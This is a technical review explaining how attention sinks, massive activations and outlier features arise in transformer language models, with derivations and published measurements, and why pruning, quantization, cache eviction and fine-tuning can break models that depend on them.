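# Attention sinks, massive activations and outlier features, and the risks of editing models that depend on them

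## The parts of a transformer, its training artifacts and the ways a model is edited

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. Training adjusts its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed afterwards, until the network predicts text or classifies images well. Training also produces artifacts, which are regularities in the network that nobody designed and that arise from the training setup, not from the task. For example, a few internal values grow thousands of times larger than their neighbours, some channels have large values on almost every input, and the first token of a text often draws most of the attention, whatever that token is.

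Training artifacts matter in practice because engineers compress finished models, rewrite facts in them, steer them and train them further for safety. By then, the rest of the network may depend on the artifact. A feature is load-bearing if removing it from the finished model damages the model's behaviour, even if a model trained without it would do as well. Whether the architecture requires a feature is therefore a separate question from whether a particular trained model depends on it, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

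### From token to prediction

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the standard design as Meta's Llama models use it, and many other open language models stay close to it. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token $x_t$ picks out one row of a learned table $E$:

$$h_t = E[x_t]$$

The row is a vector of $d$ numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B), and each of the $d$ entries is a channel. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input.

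The vectors for all tokens form a matrix $H_1$, which passes through a long series of blocks, alternately attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Each block computes something and adds it on:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is a single number in the stream, at one token and one channel. Blocks only add to the stream, so a large value that an early block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative.

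RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to a fixed length before the block receives it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

(Real models also multiply each channel by a learned scale.) When one channel is much larger than the rest, RMSNorm shrinks the others sharply. For example, if 4,096 channels all hold 0.2, each holds 1 after RMSNorm. If one of them is raised to 2,000, that channel comes out at 64 and the others at about 0.006, so the block's input retains almost none of what they encoded about the word.

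An attention block moves information between tokens. It contains many attention heads, and each head multiplies every normalized vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The softmax function turns the match between token $i$'s query and the keys up to that point into weights $a_{ij}$, and the head's output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

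The weights are positive and add up to one. Even when no earlier token is relevant, the head has to put its attention somewhere.

A feed-forward block works on each token separately, by multiplying two projections of the same normalized vector $\tilde h$ and projecting the result back into the stream:

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

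Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. The output can therefore grow roughly as the square of a projection, which is how the largest values in the stream originate.

After the last block, one more RMSNorm and one more matrix give a probability for every possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly those probabilities fit a real text of $T$ tokens:

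$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A model that always spread its bet evenly over five tokens, one of them right, would have a perplexity of 5. Lower is better.

### Outlier features, massive activations, sinks and registers

Outlier features are channels whose values are far larger than those of other channels, often across many tokens. Researchers first noticed them in BERT, an early Google model that fills in masked words. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that one of BERT-base's 768 channels held the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors they examined. Which channel becomes the outlier seems to be accidental, since it changed when they trained their own models from different random starting weights.

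Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, then measured how much BERT depends on such channels. BERT uses LayerNorm, an older method similar to RMSNorm, with a learned scale and bias for each channel. They set the scale and bias of two outlier channels to zero in all twelve layers, which changed 48 of the model's more than 100 million parameters. BERT's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Doing the same to two random channels gave a loss of 2.31.

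The definition most later work uses comes from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*. A channel counts as an outlier feature if its values reach a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters they counted about 150,000 such values per sequence, all in six channels. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, prefer a measure without a fixed cutoff. They take the root-mean-square size $s_j$ of each channel over many tokens and compute the kurtosis:

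$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}$$

It equals 1 when all channels are the same size and approaches $d$ when a single channel dominates. Newer models still have outlier features. *OSC* (2026) shows them in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, where they appear as vertical stripes on a heatmap because the same channels are large at every token.

A massive activation is an extremely large, nearly constant value in a few fixed channels of the residual stream at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and gave a loose criterion of a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four such values among about 40,000, in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest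 averaged 2,557 over a hundred texts, with a standard deviation of 141. The tokens and channels where massive activations occur are called spike tokens and spike channels.

Most newer models also have massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked 24 recent checkpoints and found that 20 met the criterion, with a peak near 700,000 in Gemma3-27B. Of the four that failed, three were Qwen3.5 models with small activations throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 7,968 and failed only because the median at that token was also high.

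Researchers often confuse outlier features with massive activations. An outlier feature is a channel whose values are large at many tokens. A massive activation is a single large value at one channel and one token, and the same channel may be unremarkable at the next token. The two need not share channels. By Dettmers's definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of these channels has massive activations. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the competing names in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, including "massive spike", "activation spike", "token-wise outlier" and "residual-state peak" for massive activations. An and colleagues (2025) use "outlier" for both outlier features and massive activations.

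An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reported that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which marks boundaries, and suggested that this works as a "no-op" for heads whose function does not apply. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and traced the effect to the requirement that softmax weights add up to one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token whose total attention received from all $L$ tokens exceeds $\tau$ times the average. Since each token gives out exactly one unit of attention, the average is always one. With $\tau = 1000$, a value from the literature, a sink in a text of 4,096 tokens must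 receive about a quarter of all attention, and no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens can qualify. Many studies instead use the sink ratio, which measures how often attention heads give the first token more than a set share of their attention.

Register tokens are extra input tokens that remedy an artifact in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 2% of patch tokens came out with roughly ten times the usual norm. These tokens were mostly in plain background and held information about the image as a whole. Registers have no image content and are meant to give the model a place for global or surplus computation. The high-norm patches disappeared when the model was trained again with a few registers added.

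### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers have three ways to find out whether a model depends on a feature.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero and measures what the model loses. It is a harsh test because the later blocks may never have received a zero there in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), which uses ablation to remove unwanted behaviour, warns that a zero can carry "a strong idiosyncratic signal". *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that, since all blocks share one residual stream, an odd value from an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later blocks.

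Mean replacement sets an activation to its average over many inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this removes the variation between inputs and keeps what is constant. If a model still works well after mean replacement, it makes little use of that variation, but it may still need the constant part.

Retraining means training a new model in which the feature cannot form, or would serve no purpose, and comparing its quality with the original's. Of these tests, only retraining provides evidence about whether the architecture needs the feature.

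An invented example shows how the results can come apart. Suppose a small network answers yes or no according to the sign of

$$y = s + 0.01c - 10$$

where $s$ lies between −1 and 1 and carries all the information about the question, and $c$ is a channel that holds a number between 999 and 1,001 on every input. Normally $0.01c$ cancels the −10 and $y$ is practically equal to $s$. Set $c$ to zero, and $y$ never rises above −9, so the network answers no to everything. Set $c$ to its average of 1,000, and $y$ equals $s$ exactly. Train a new network with neither $c$ nor the −10, and it computes $y = s$ and does just as well. The channel fails zero ablation and passes the other two tests. It tells the network nothing about the question, the task does not require it, and this network cannot work without it.

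LLaMA2-7B behaves much like the toy model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that setting its four massive activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, while setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. They also found that small models trained with explicit bias terms in attention did not form massive activations.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing activations in convolutional image networks was clearly less damaging than replacing them with their mean, so mean replacement is not always gentler. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) avoids choosing between the two by searching for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

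Retraining a model with a change that removes one feature may also remove something else. When Luo and colleagues trained a BERT-like model without position information, the outliers vanished, but perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. Such a comparison means little unless the two models are about equally good. Even when they are, researchers disagree about whether the spikes can be removed. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave a transformer a separate protected channel for its answer, and the spikes formed again inside that channel. But Sun and colleagues (2026) suppressed spikes and sinks independently without making language modelling worse.

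### What people do to finished models

An edit is any change to a finished model's weights, number format or activations. The main kinds are these:

- Pruning deletes part of a model, for instance the weights with the smallest product of magnitude and input size, the rule that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*.
- Cache eviction throws away the stored keys and values of some earlier tokens to save memory.
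- Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits, typically on a grid scaled to the largest value present.
- Fact rewriting alters selected weights so that the model completes a sentence such as "The capital of X is" differently.
- Selective retraining updates only a small chosen set of weights on new data.
- Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to push its behaviour in some direction.
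- Safety fine-tuning trains the model further to refuse harmful requests, and unlearning trains it to lose particular knowledge.

Setting a massive activation to zero wrecks the model, but an editor could reasonably mistake it for noise. Its value hardly varies, so it carries almost no information about the input, and it often occurs on a full stop or the BOS token. Ranking features by how much they reveal about the text will therefore put it near the bottom.

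A large weight can also be unimportant. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) studied super weights, which are single weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. Two OLMo models depended on their super weights. Zeroing the top weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, although they are larger than those of OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83).

Cache eviction can cause a failure that is harder to notice than a wrecked model. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book with a cache of only the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158. With the first four tokens kept in the cache, it was 5.40. The failure starts only when the text outgrows the cache and the sink drops out, so the edited model still passes a benchmark of short questions.

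Disabling an outlier channel can also harm some tasks much more than others. After fine-tuning BERT on a set of language tasks, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one of its two outlier channels. Accuracy on film-review sentiment dropped by 0.6 points, while the score for judging whether two sentences mean the same dropped by 23.4. Disabling the other channel instead lowered the score for sentence similarity by 4.4 points and for grammar judgements by 22.2. Someone who tested only sentiment would have concluded that the first channel was unimportant. When they disabled both channels before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so BERT could learn to work without them. They also noted that an attacker could degrade a model by changing a few dozen numbers, and that its owners might find out late because the model does not break completely.

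## How a few weights create massive activations

Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that massive activations appear suddenly rather than building up over many layers. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's activations are still ordinary after the first layer, but one of them exceeds 2,000 after the second. Researchers have since traced this jump to a small number of weights in one or two early feed-forward blocks.

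### From injection to cancellation

A different group, Sun and colleagues (2026), measured what each block adds to the spike channels. In their terms, a step-up block adds the spike and a step-down block cancels it. They number attention and feed-forward blocks in one sequence, so each layer has two numbers, and the even-numbered blocks are feed-forward.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
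|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |

Block 4 of Llama 2 7B is the feed-forward block of the second layer, which agrees with the 2024 finding. Before that block, a token that is about to spike has values of normal size. Afterwards the spike persists because the values that the middle blocks add to the spike channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. For example, if block 4 adds 2,500 and each of the next 57 blocks adds or subtracts 10, the value stays between 1,930 and 3,070, even if all 57 changes have the same sign.

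The step-down blocks then add a value of about the same size and the opposite sign. Most of them are feed-forward blocks, but some are attention blocks, including block 55 of Qwen2.5 7B and the only step-down block of Qwen3 14B.

The cancellation may explain why the first token produces massive activations again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this observation in its main test model but leaves it unexplained. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the last two layers contain the step-down blocks, and a block has to produce a very large output to cancel a spike.

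### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

A hidden unit in a feed-forward block is one product of the block's two projections, and Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units per block. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found that a few hidden units in the second layer of Llama-3-8B already had extremely large values before $W_{\text{down}}$.

Sun and colleagues (2026) derived how this happens. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $w_{ki}$ be the weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects hidden unit $i$ to output channel $k$. For a normalized input $\tilde h$, the block adds this to channel $k$:

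$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h)$$

In Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes the gate values of spike tokens, so they replaced $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$:

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries. Only the symmetric part of $U_k$ affects the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions $s_m$ (its eigenvectors), each with a strength $\lambda_m$ (its eigenvalue):

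$$\tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

In ordinary channels no eigenvalue stands out. In spike channels one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for every spike channel. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, so $s\cdot\tilde h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and $s$. Therefore

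$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

(The last line of the published derivation has $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the square.)

In an invented example with $d = 4096$ and $\lambda = 2$, an input with a cosine of 0.5 to the direction $s$ gives $2 \times 4096 \times 0.25 = 2048$, while an input with a cosine of 0.02 gives about 3.3. A cosine 25 times larger therefore produces an output 625 times larger. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.02 is close to what one would expect for an unrelated token.

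The large eigenvalue comes from a few unusual weights. In spike channels, $w_{ki}$ is abnormally large for certain hidden units, and their rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. A single unit with parallel rows contributes one eigenvalue, $\lambda_k = w_{ki}\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert u_i\rVert$, with an eigenvector along the rows. If the rows were perpendicular, the unit would contribute two eigenvalues of half that size with opposite signs, and no single direction would dominate.

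Under this formula, only a few channels spike because few have a large $\lambda_k$. These channels share the direction $s$, so they spike together, and the ratios between their values stay fixed because $\cos^2\theta$ is the same for all of them. If a second channel in the example has $\lambda = -1.2$, its value is about −1,229 whenever the first is 2,048.

Measurements from 2024 fit this prediction closely. Sun and colleagues found that the second largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages −1,507, with a standard deviation of 83, or 5.5% of the mean's magnitude. The percentage is the same for the largest activation, as expected if both are constants multiplied by the same varying factor.

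### What makes a token a spike token

A token spikes if its input to the step-up block points far enough towards $s$. The first token nearly always does in the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues (2026) tested. They placed each token in the vocabulary at the first position and counted how many produced massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did (99.65%). Across seven models, the share ranged from 98.4% in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in two Qwen3 models. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings have barely changed from their random starting values. The tokens that spike at the first position rarely do so at later positions.

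Attention treats the first token differently because no other token precedes it. The softmax has only one entry to weigh, so the weight is always 1 and each head's output is simply the first token's own value vector. Adding up the heads gives

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\,\tilde h_1$$

where $W_V$ produces a head's value vector and $W_O$ projects it back into the residual stream. The expression contains no queries, keys or other tokens. It is a fixed linear map, the same for every text, and in trained models it turns the first token towards $s$. It also follows that one test per vocabulary item settles the matter for every possible text, since nothing later in the text can influence the first token.

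Full stops and line breaks sometimes behave much like the first token. A token's vector has a larger norm than others after RMSNorm if its large entries lie in channels with large learned scales. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of these delimiters align closely with the scales. Many heads in the early attention blocks then give most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself. Its attention output is therefore close to what it would be at the first position, and the same linear map turns it towards $s$.

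This explanation of why delimiters spike is incomplete. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break in a text spikes, although later ones have the same embedding, so earlier tokens must have some influence.

Models also differ in which tokens have massive activations. In their 2024 survey, Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, but also at delimiters and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", in LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-2. They suggested that models use the first token because every later token can attend to it, and delimiters because using them loses little meaning.

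Oh and colleagues moved the BOS token around in a short text to separate its effect from that of position. In Llama 2 models, the first token spikes whatever it is, and a BOS token in the middle does not. In Llama-3-8B, the first token spikes, and so does BOS wherever it appears. In Mistral-7B without BOS, the first word does not spike, but the first full stop does. Adding BOS at the start makes BOS spike instead of the full stop.

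The vocabulary test did not include Mistral, so its figure of more than 98% does not cover every model. BOS normally comes first, so these differences appear only when someone leaves it out or moves it. An editor who locates the spike in one prompt format may find it on a different token in another.

### One layer, one input channel or one weight

Three other groups locate the source of the spike more narrowly, in the normalization and feed-forward weights of a single layer, in a single input channel, or in a single weight. Their findings are mostly compatible because the signal passes through all of these places in turn.

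Shi and colleagues found that the spike in Qwen3-4B begins in layer 7, whatever the task and whether the input has ten tokens or more than a thousand. In that layer, the first token's values are concentrated in channels where the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block has large learned scales, so RMSNorm makes the token's vector much longer than those of other tokens. When they removed this RMSNorm, the spike still formed but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, the first token still reached elevated values in the middle layers, but these faded in deeper ones. They concluded that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the spike and that RMSNorm controls its size.

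RMSNorm's role is consistent with the amplifier formula of Sun and colleagues (2026). They multiplied RMSNorm's learned scales into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, which leaves the output unchanged, so large scales make $\lambda_k$ larger in the formula.

The claim that a single layer is responsible is harder to defend. If elevated values appear even without that layer's feed-forward block, other parts of the model can also produce them. Shi and colleagues list only layer 4 for Qwen2.5 7B, but the model has step-up blocks in layers 4 and 5. They list layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Oh and colleagues found the spike in layer 2 of its predecessor, Llama-3-8B.

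Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined the input to the step-up block by giving LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens without BOS. In their detailed example, channel 894, which they call the gating channel, was 8.8 in the first token's normalized input, and every other channel of that token was below 2 in magnitude. In the other four tokens, channel 894 ranged from −0.8 to 1.0.

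To test whether the channel causes the spike, they fed the block random numbers from a distribution with occasional very large values. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. Because the inputs were random, the response must come from the block's weights.

They also proved what happens when one input channel $c$ has a very large positive value $x$. The output approaches

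$$F(\tilde h) \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\,g_{ic}>0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,w_{\cdot i}$$

where $g_{ic}$ and $u_{ic}$ are the weights from channel $c$ to hidden unit $i$, and $w_{\cdot i}$ is that unit's column of $W_{\text{down}}$. For channel 894, a single hidden unit, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in this sum. Its column has a few very large entries, in the same channels as the spike. The output is therefore that one column multiplied by a large number.

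If the direction $s$ lies mostly along one channel, $(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$ is close to $x^2$ and the two formulas agree. Mao and colleagues still object to the earlier derivation because it assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. They compared the gate's input with its output in six models, and the assumption roughly held only in LLaMA-2-7B, where the cosine similarity between input and output was 0.97, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

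This objection affects the derivation more than its result. SiLU turns 8 into 7.997 and −8 into −0.003, so hidden units with strongly positive gate values still behave linearly, and those with strongly negative ones contribute almost nothing. The quadratic form still holds if the sum includes only the units whose gates are open, as it does in the newer theorem. The correction also explains why the gating channel works in only one direction. It has to be large and positive in the Llama models, and large and negative in Qwen2.5-1.5B and QwQ-32B.

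Whether one channel controls the spike alone is less certain. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token with a range of values and measured the share of attention the token received in the next layer, which normally depends on the spike. The share stayed near its usual 89% for every value down to about −2.5, and fell to 46% only at −7.5 and below. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this channel, so the first token still behaved like a spike token when given an ordinary value there. Its other channels probably contribute too, which fits a direction $s$ spread over several channels better than one controlling channel. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that explaining some models may require more than one channel.

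*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the spike to a single entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, at the output end of the block. Hidden unit $i$ has a large value, the weight $w_{ki}$ is also large, and their product makes up nearly all of the output in channel $k$. A super weight can therefore be found quickly by running one prompt and recording the largest value entering and leaving $W_{\text{down}}$ in each layer. Where both jump, the position of the large input gives the weight's column and the position of the large output gives its row.

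Setting the super weight to zero in Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%, confirming that the weight causes most of it. The remaining quarter must come from other weights. Removing the super weight ruins the model, and putting the massive activation back restores only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also has other effects. These may arise because the weight acts on the same channel at every token, including tokens without a massive activation.

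### The same hidden units

The coordinates these groups published show how closely their accounts match. The table below lists the spike channels (Sun and colleagues, 2024; Sun and colleagues, 2026), the two hidden units with the largest values (Oh and colleagues), the super weights (Yu and colleagues), and the units that the gating channel drives (Mao and colleagues).

| Model | Spike channels | Largest hidden units | Super weight (row, column) | Units driven by the gating channel |
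|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 7890, 10411 | 2533, 7890 | 10411, 7890 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 7678, 8811 | 4743, 7678 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 2427, 198 | – | 2427, 198 (in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) |

A super weight's row corresponds to a spike channel, and its column to one of the largest hidden units. The groups therefore found the same hidden units by different methods, but they describe different sets of weights. Oh and colleagues study the full rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that lead into a unit, which contain 8,192 weights per unit in Llama-3-8B. Mao and colleagues study only the entries of those rows that come from the gating channel, together with the unit's column of $W_{\text{down}}$, which contains the super weight. If an edit protected only the super weight, it could still change the weights that feed it.

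The last row also supports layer 2 over layer 6 in the disagreement about Llama 3.1. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained Llama 3.1 8B, and Mao and colleagues found its spike in the second layer, in the same two hidden units as in Llama 3 8B.

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, shows why all spike channels share one direction. Yu and colleagues list six super weights for it, more than for any other model they examined. Three are in the third layer, all in column 808, and three are in the fifth layer, all in column 2723. Both sets are in rows 525, 1113 and 1693. So in each of these layers, one hidden unit feeds the same three channels, and whatever activates that unit makes all three spike.

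### Spikes in other architectures

Mixture-of-experts models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Oh and colleagues found that the second-layer router in Mixtral-8x7B gives one expert a far higher probability than the rest when the input is BOS. The largest hidden unit in that expert is number 7310, as in Mistral-7B. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* likewise traces massive activations to the $W_{\text{down}}$ output of very few experts. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model repeat itself uninformatively.

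Image tokens can spike in the same way. *Mind the Spike* (2026) applies the amplifier account to 25 models that process both images and text, and links each spike channel to an outlier row in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrix of an early feed-forward block. Image tokens spiked in ten of the 25 models.

Multiplying two projections makes large spikes easy to produce, but models can also form them without this multiplication. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports spikes in feed-forward blocks with and without gates, traces them to the up-projection, and argues that they are not specific to SwiGLU, the gated design in Llama models. Sun and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changing only the feed-forward block. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GeLU, an older design that does not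 multiply two projections. Perplexity was 10.1 with both.

The largest activation was 688 with a purely linear block and 637 with attention blocks in place of the feed-forward ones. In both models, the spikes built up over several layers instead of appearing in one. The GeLU result shows that a sudden spike does not require quadratic growth. When its input is large, a GeLU block's output grows only in proportion to that input, and RMSNorm limits the input's size, so most of the amplification has to come from large weights.

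## How massive activations produce attention sinks, and what sinks do

Massive activations affect attention mainly through RMSNorm, which shrinks the other channels of a spike token's vector before each block receives it.

### From a spike to a constant vector

A hypothetical spike token has 4,096 channels, two of which hold 1,000 while the others hold 1. Its length is $\sqrt{2\times 1000^2 + 4094} \approx 1415.7$, so RMSNorm multiplies every channel by $\sqrt{4096}/1415.7 \approx 0.0452$. The two spike channels become 45.2 and the others become 0.045. The two spike channels make up 99.8% of the vector's squared length.

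If all 4,094 ordinary channels change sign, the old and new vectors still have a cosine of 0.996 after RMSNorm. Without the spikes, they would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The size of the spikes also hardly matters. Both spike channels come out of RMSNorm at 45.2 whether they hold 1,000 or 2,000.

After RMSNorm, a spike token's vector therefore depends mostly on which channels spike and the ratio between their values, and spike tokens share both. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, the normalization step of layer 3 turns both the first token and the first full stop into vectors with two clearly non-zero entries. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in the same model, the vectors of spike tokens differ from one another before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

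Chen and colleagues, who describe massive spikes as bias vectors, measured how much the normalized vector varies between texts. In LLaMA-2-7B, the variance per channel is about 0.0001 for the sink token and about 1 for ordinary tokens. They add that a model can have several such constant vectors, and that each sink token matches one of them.

### From a constant vector to a sink

An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by the matrix $W_K$. If $C$ is the set of spike channels and $w_c$ is the column of $W_K$ for channel $c$, the key of a spike token is

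$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K\tilde h \approx \sum_{c\in C}\tilde h_c\, w_c$$

With two spike channels, the key is a sum of two fixed columns, each multiplied by a nearly fixed number, so it is almost the same for every text.

A constant key attracts attention only if other tokens' queries point towards it. Chen and colleagues found that the sink's vector is roughly perpendicular to those of ordinary tokens before the head applies $W_K$. Afterwards, the sink's key has a cosine of about −0.55 with ordinary keys. Ordinary queries have a cosine of about 0.50 with the sink's key and about −0.20 with ordinary keys.

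Some heads lack this geometry. In the heads without a sink that Sun and colleagues (2026) examined, queries are about as close to the spike token's key as to other keys, and attention follows the content of the text. The spike thus gives every head in the later layers a constant key, and each head's weights determine whether the spike token becomes a sink in that head.

Most current language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of channels in queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. This could disturb the arrangement by turning a distant query away from the sink's key. Chen and colleagues found that two channels provide about 75% of the positive part of the sink's attention score, and that these usually lie among the slowest-rotating pairs, around number 55 of 64. With the common RoPE base of 10,000, that pair turns only about 21 degrees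 over 1,000 tokens, while the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token.

The softmax then turns a lead in score into a near-monopoly. Suppose a query gives the sink a score of 10 and each of 999 other tokens a score of 0. The sink's share of attention is

$$a = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999} = \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}025} \approx 0.957$$

The other 999 tokens share the remaining 4.3%. In a longer text, the same lead would give the sink a smaller share of the attention, such as 69% with 9,999 other tokens.

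### What the head outputs with and without the sink

Let $v_{\text{sink}}$ be the sink's value vector, and let $\bar v$ be the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by their attention after rescaling those weights to add up to one. The head's output is

$$o = a\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\,\bar v$$

In many heads, $v_{\text{sink}}$ is close to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the sink's constant vector lies in directions that the value matrix $W_V$ shrinks to almost nothing, while ordinary tokens' vectors are spread over all of the matrix's directions. The head's output is then roughly $(1-a)\,\bar v$, or 4.3% of the average in the example.

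*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats $1-a$ as a gate that the head gets for free. If $z_j$ are the attention scores and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the gate is

$$1-a = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}} e^{z_j} - z_{\text{sink}}\Big)$$

The gate opens when another token scores high enough to draw attention away from the sink. If one of the 999 tokens scores 12 instead of 0, it receives 88% of the attention, the sink receives 12%, and the other 998 tokens together receive about half a percent.

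Deleting the sink forces the gate to 1. In the original example, where no token matches the query, the output becomes $\bar v$, which is 23 times larger than before. A head that used to add almost nothing now adds the average value vector of 999 irrelevant tokens, and the same happens in every other head that relied on the sink. This explains why perplexity rises sharply when the first tokens drop out of the cache.

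The sink token's value vector is not always negligible. Sun and colleagues split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B into the part from spike tokens and the part from all other tokens, using the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The part from spike tokens was nearly identical at every position, and it was similar for other inputs. A head that attends mostly to the sink may therefore add a small fixed vector rather than nothing, in which case deleting the sink would also remove that vector.

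### Switching heads off and limiting mixing

Chen and colleagues credit Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort's *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) with the idea that sinks let a head do nothing. Guo, Pai and colleagues' *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) extended this idea to heads that are inactive on most inputs and active on particular ones.

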